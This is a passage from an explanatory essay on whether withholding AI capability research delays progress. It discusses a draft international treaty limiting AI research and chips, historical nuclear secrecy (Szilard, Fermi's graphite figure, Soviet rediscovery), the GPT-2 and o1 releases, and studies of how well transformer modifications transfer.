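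Their reason is that better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and allow at most 16 H100s (advanced Nvidia AI chips), or chips of equivalent power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to do 10²⁴ calculations. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than a month. A single discovery as important as the transformer could suddenly make the limits less effective, and a completely different approach to AI might barely need such chips.

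The restrictions would apply to better ways of training general-purpose AI systems, training methods that evade monitoring, and better AI chips and ways of making them. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments would have to monitor it. Member governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

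Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the start unless a government commission approved its publication. MIRI's 2018 rule also made secrecy the default, but it applied only to people who had chosen to work there. The nuclear rule can cover ideas that private citizens develop, and American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The government sued a magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

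Enforcement would be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but concede that a small one might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

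Carlsmith thinks a government serious about banning such research at home could deter most of it, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. He is much less optimistic about checking on a rival country. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but a few people working on algorithms leave little for inspectors to find. Being confident that nobody was doing this work would also require surveillance that he finds "extremely scary in itself".

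Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a group with 10% of a leading developer's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A group with 1% would need about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have fewer chips for experiments. He therefore thinks that limits on chips could keep others from catching up for at least a few years, even if limits on research worked badly. That is a far longer delay than one researcher could expect to cause by withholding an idea.

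A ban on publishing would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, because publishing is done in the open. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the delay model, a law that deterred 18 of the 20 groups from publishing would raise the average wait from one year to ten. But the law wouldn't stop a group from finding the idea and using it in secret, so the delay to AI could be much shorter.

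Someone who discovered a dangerous idea by accident might also lose control of it. Under the draft, governments would set up secure channels for reporting such discoveries and share the reports with the international body. Another article requires that body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An alignment researcher who reported a new training method would in effect be giving it to the two governments best able to use it. Carlsmith raises a similar problem with international safety reviews, since any country that submitted its methods would expect its rivals to learn them. If nobody else is close to finding an idea, telling no one would be safer than reporting it.

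The strongest objection on grounds of free inquiry is that the line between legal and illegal research would be vague. Officials would decide what counted as a significant increase in capability, and could change the definition as the technology changed. The inventors of RLHF might have needed permission to teach it under such a law. Researchers who weren't sure where the line was would probably avoid safe topics too. Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to leave room for alignment research, since the delay is meant to give that research time.

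Bourgon agrees that governments have sometimes restrained a technology too much. He thinks they slowed nuclear power far more than its risks justified, and calls the result a tragedy. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that the alternative is worse because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling superintelligence. That may be right, but it will persuade only people who already think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

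Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Interest in the idea has grown, and in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that could slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide and that every side could verify. Bourgon suggests starting with a much smaller agreement, in which the United States and China would both stop companies from openly releasing models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Each country could easily check whether the other was complying. But this would restrict only finished models, so companies and researchers could still publish the ideas behind them.

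## How long have withheld results stayed unknown?

The delay model uses invented rates of discovery, but there are a few real cases where we know how long a result stayed secret. The fullest record comes from nuclear physics, because historians have read the letters, telegrams and secret reports of physicists who tried to withhold their results in 1939 and 1940. Two later cases come from AI companies.

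How long a result stayed unknown depends partly on what was withheld. Some holders hid the idea itself, so outsiders didn't know there was anything to look for. Others announced that something worked but withheld either the method or only the finished product.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled the Nazis for England, began thinking about how to release the energy inside atoms. He imagined a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) striking another nucleus and knocking out two more neutrons, each of which would do the same. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

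Szilard patented this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*. Senior British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. As the historian Alex Wellerstein explained to Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Szilard's patent relied on a nuclear process that nobody had yet found. (MIRI had commissioned the interview, four years before it adopted its own policy.)

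Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction stayed obscure for about five years, mainly because the people he told didn't believe him and less because of secrecy.

In January 1939, news reached New York of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. Szilard saw at once that fission might release the extra neutrons he needed. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real. People still disagree in much the same way about capability insights.

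On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was studying fission in Paris. Szilard said he might later send a cable asking him not to publish. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and sent their own papers to a journal, the *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. A chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, and the Columbia group had not yet published its estimate of about two.

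Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan would have protected the physicists' credit, a protection most safety researchers can't expect when they withhold results today. Two leading British physicists supported it, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work.

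Joliot-Curie refused on 7 April. He believed in the international fellowship of science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that someone else would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power research. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to their first result, so the secret already seemed to be out.

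On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group had kept its own estimate private for about five weeks. As in the unilateralist's curse, the least worried team had decided for everyone. The French paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them in Britain decided to warn the government, and physicists in Germany sent two separate letters to the authorities.

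Wellerstein still credits Szilard's campaign with getting physicists to think about secrecy and leading to the first serious system for reviewing their papers for security.

### What physicists worked out separately

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939. American scientists mostly kept publishing until June 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no help from the government. Leo Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back a paper, since they had not yet established their reputations.

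Szilard finished a paper in February 1940 that concluded there was a good chance of building a nuclear reactor, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. That same month, Werner Heisenberg completed a long report for the German army on reactor designs. French and Soviet physicists had also realised that a reactor could work with the right material to slow the neutrons down. Szilard therefore kept some useful calculations secret, but not the basic idea.

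In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in a memorandum, which the British government kept secret, that an atomic bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium instead of tons. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that about ten kilograms would be enough. They hadn't yet published their paper when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Both the Soviet calculation and the British memorandum built on an earlier paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should.

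Peierls published one step and withheld the next, which Zeldovich and Khariton found within about a year. A commenter warned Wentworth of the same danger, using the hypothetical example of a researcher who publishes 19 insights and withholds the twentieth.

The Germans apparently didn't take that step. The British captured Heisenberg at the end of the war and secretly recorded his conversations. When he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he was still very unclear about how much uranium a bomb needed. Some historians think he had never worked it out, others think he hadn't tried very hard, and one thinks he knew and concealed it. But the answer seems to have had little influence on the German project during the same five years in which two Soviet physicists found it and Soviet spies delivered it again.

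In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which was later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Szilard persuaded him to withhold his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step in the process and hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication, which helped Breit get his committee accepted.

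Researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium itself that December. They submitted their results to the same journal, but the details remained unpublished until after the war, as Inference (2021) notes in a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy. The details stayed out of print for at least four and a half years, but spies passed some secrets of the bomb to Moscow much sooner.

### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

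The strongest claim for the physicists' silence concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a respected senior colleague, persuaded him to keep it secret.

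In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, a rare form of water they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart therefore thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this story. They translated German wartime reports and repeated the calculations with modern data. Both sides had measured *L*, the distance neutrons travelled through graphite before the material absorbed them, and had calculated absorption from

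σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²),

where *N* is the density of atoms and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The Americans used 4.1 for σₛ and the Germans rounded it to 4, but the modern value is 4.93. The American results for absorption were therefore about 20% too high, and the German ones slightly worse.

Correcting the error still leaves the German graphite looking poor. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, so the second column gives all the impurities as an equivalent amount of boron:

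| Graphite | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an early American grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, American, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, used in the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

A colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible if the graphite's neutron absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the Siemens graphite and attributed 7.5 of that to the carbon itself, so even perfectly pure graphite seemed barely good enough. In April 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported that the sample had contained boron. The army acknowledged the boron in its February 1942 review but considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. Less than two years after Fermi measured his figure, the Germans had therefore worked out part of what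 they would have learned from it.

The Germans still lacked a clean raw material for graphite. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42, and the first reactor started in December 1942. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the true one, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got it by mistake. When his team repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

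Park and colleagues are convincing about the graphite Germany had, but less able to show what the Germans would have done with Fermi's figure. If Bothe had seen it before his own test, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample, at a time when the German army was still interested in reactors. But someone would still have had to find better coke in a country already short of it.

According to *New report* (2015), Grace's study for MIRI reached a similarly cautious conclusion, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This is a fair reading of the evidence, and withholding the figure was a reasonable bet in 1940 even if it turned out not to matter.

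The secrecy also misled allies. The French team had been relying on heavy water, and after some of its members escaped to England in 1940, the British followed their lead and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Weart thought Fermi's measurement could have led them to a different approach.

### Silence as a clue

Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, wanted his country to resume nuclear research during the war but couldn't persuade his colleagues. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, less than two years after Breit's committee began its work.

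According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself. A Soviet agent had already sent Moscow a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible. The report arrived in October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942.

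Flerov learned from the missing papers that other people thought a bomb was worth building, which the secrecy was supposed to hide. He couldn't learn from them how to build one. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to make the journals look normal. An AI company that publishes regularly on one subject and then abruptly stops could give itself away the same way. MIRI ran less risk of this because it stopped publishing most of its work all at once and said so.

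After Hiroshima, nobody had to infer that the Americans had a bomb programme, as Flerov had. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, taking about as long as the Americans had. But those four years aren't a good measure of how fast people can rediscover a secret, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

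The hydrogen bomb is a better test. The information Fuchs passed on about it was misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists tested a design of their own in 1953. In November 1955, three years after the Americans first exploded their successful design, they tested one with similar features. They knew such a bomb was possible and their government was willing to spend almost anything on it, but they still took several years to find the idea and make it work.

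### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper describing the design but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had rebuilt it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released their model, which was the same size, in August, six months after the announcement.

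Leahy, later of Conjecture, was still a student and had planned to release his version of GPT-2 even earlier. He changed his mind that June after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He came to think that GPT-2 mattered less than the precedent, because some later model might really be dangerous and developers would then need a habit of respecting each other's caution. Because his version turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, withholding it had almost no effect on who could get such a model, though it may have helped establish that habit.

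OpenAI had withheld a finished product but published the idea and most of the details. Outsiders with little money took six months to rebuild something they already understood, which is very weak evidence of how long it takes to discover an idea.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI withheld more when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. The company published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think, but it didn't explain the training method and kept the model's full reasoning hidden from users.

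DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released DeepSeek-R1 and a paper describing the training. Much of the method was simple. The company gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions, and rewarded it for correct answers. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week.

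The secret lasted longer than 130 days, because OpenAI had the method before it announced o1. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used back in February 2024, and may have been heading in this direction anyway. But every competitor could see from OpenAI's charts that the approach was worth a large investment, and two of them soon had results to publish.

A single case is also weak evidence of how quickly rediscovery usually happens. If rivals find such methods at a constant average rate, as in the delay model, one wait of 130 days would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average wait anywhere from about five weeks to 14 years.

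People sometimes use another measure, the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download. But this gap depends on more than how long company secrets last. It could be long even if there are no secrets, because a developer of open models may know exactly how a rival trained its system but lack the chips to do the same. It could also be short while every important secret is still safe, because the developer may have copied some of the rival's abilities by training on the rival's answers, without learning the original method, or may have reached the same test score using different ideas.

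### What a new idea is usually worth

Fission, the hydrogen bomb and o1 were unusually important. Someone who thinks of a possible improvement to a neural network probably has a much less valuable idea.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published modifications to the transformer, using the same code and training for each. They found that many brought no improvement. The models were small, with about 220 million parameters. The original researchers were presumably sincere about their gains, but these often depended on the particular experiment or were no larger than the chance differences between two training runs of the same model.

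*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with larger models and 20 modifications proposed since the first study. It tested all 20 in models with 1.2 billion parameters and checked ten of them in models with 3 billion. The first study's main conclusion held. One modification increased the model's prediction error by 13%.

The inventors of these ideas had already tested them and thought them good enough to publish. An untested idea from one person is likely to do worse on average, so withholding it will usually delay nothing. The results also show that someone who can train a model only once can't tell a small real gain from luck, so the inventor would have trouble finding out whether the idea works. The 2026 study recommends training several copies with different random starting points and testing modifications at more than one model size.

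A few ideas become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty, these gains equal about 1.9 and 3.1 years of progress.

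A researcher with one computer could therefore badly underestimate another idea like the transformer. They might publish it because a small test showed only a useful gain, and a large company could then discover that the gain is much bigger at larger scale. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined didn't improve with scale like this, so small tests are usually less misleading, but the exceptions are the insights that someone worried about catastrophe would most want to recognise.

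People can find useful ideas without much computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, and estimates how much computation each took to develop. Someone limited to either the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips could still have developed half of them. A university laboratory could afford that, and so could some individuals.

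This gives a lone researcher good reason to take a promising result seriously, but it also makes the result harder to keep secret. If one person with eight chips can find and test an idea, so can thousands of others. The amount of computation needed for the innovations that did require a lot of it has doubled each year, a 32-fold increase over five years. For those, a lone researcher may have the right idea but no way to show that it works, and only a few companies could show it.

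Barnett could include only innovations that developers disclosed and used, so his list leaves out anything a company has kept to itself. It also doesn't show how many small experiments failed for each one that succeeded, though the two studies of transformer modifications suggest that a great many failed.

### Known to be possible

The cases with dates mostly support Wentworth's advice to avoid impressive demonstrations. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2, and later o1, outsiders had something similar within six months. The French paper of April 1939 had a comparable effect on governments, although nobody had built anything yet. Once people know a result is possible, they can justify spending money on it, and they know to try again if an attempt fails.

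Secrets lasted longer when rivals didn't know what they were missing. Germany's physicists knew about fission, but they don't seem to have understood how small a bomb could be, and the Allies gave them no reason to check. Soviet physicists worked this out much sooner, so it is unreliable to count on rivals not asking the right question.

Several physicists studying fission often asked the same question at about the same time. Holloway stresses that researchers in different countries were pursuing the same lines of research before anyone had a bomb project. Three groups found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and at least four groups worked out that a reactor might be possible. An idea that comes from the latest discovery in a busy field probably won't stay secret long, no matter who withholds it. Fission was an extreme example, though, because nearly every nuclear physicist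 in the world turned to it in 1939.

Any average taken from cases like these may also be too low, because we learn about most secrets when they end and so hear about the short ones first. Suppose people withhold 100 ideas, and others would take an average of ten years to rediscover each one. After two years, others will have found only about 18 of them, and those 18 will have stayed secret for an average of just under a year. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that secrets last about one year on average instead of ten.

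AI researchers began withholding ideas for fear of catastrophe only about a decade ago, so any secret of theirs that will last 20 years is still secret. The nuclear record is less affected by this problem because governments later opened their files and historians could see results that nobody had rediscovered at the time, whereas MIRI and Conjecture have not opened theirs.
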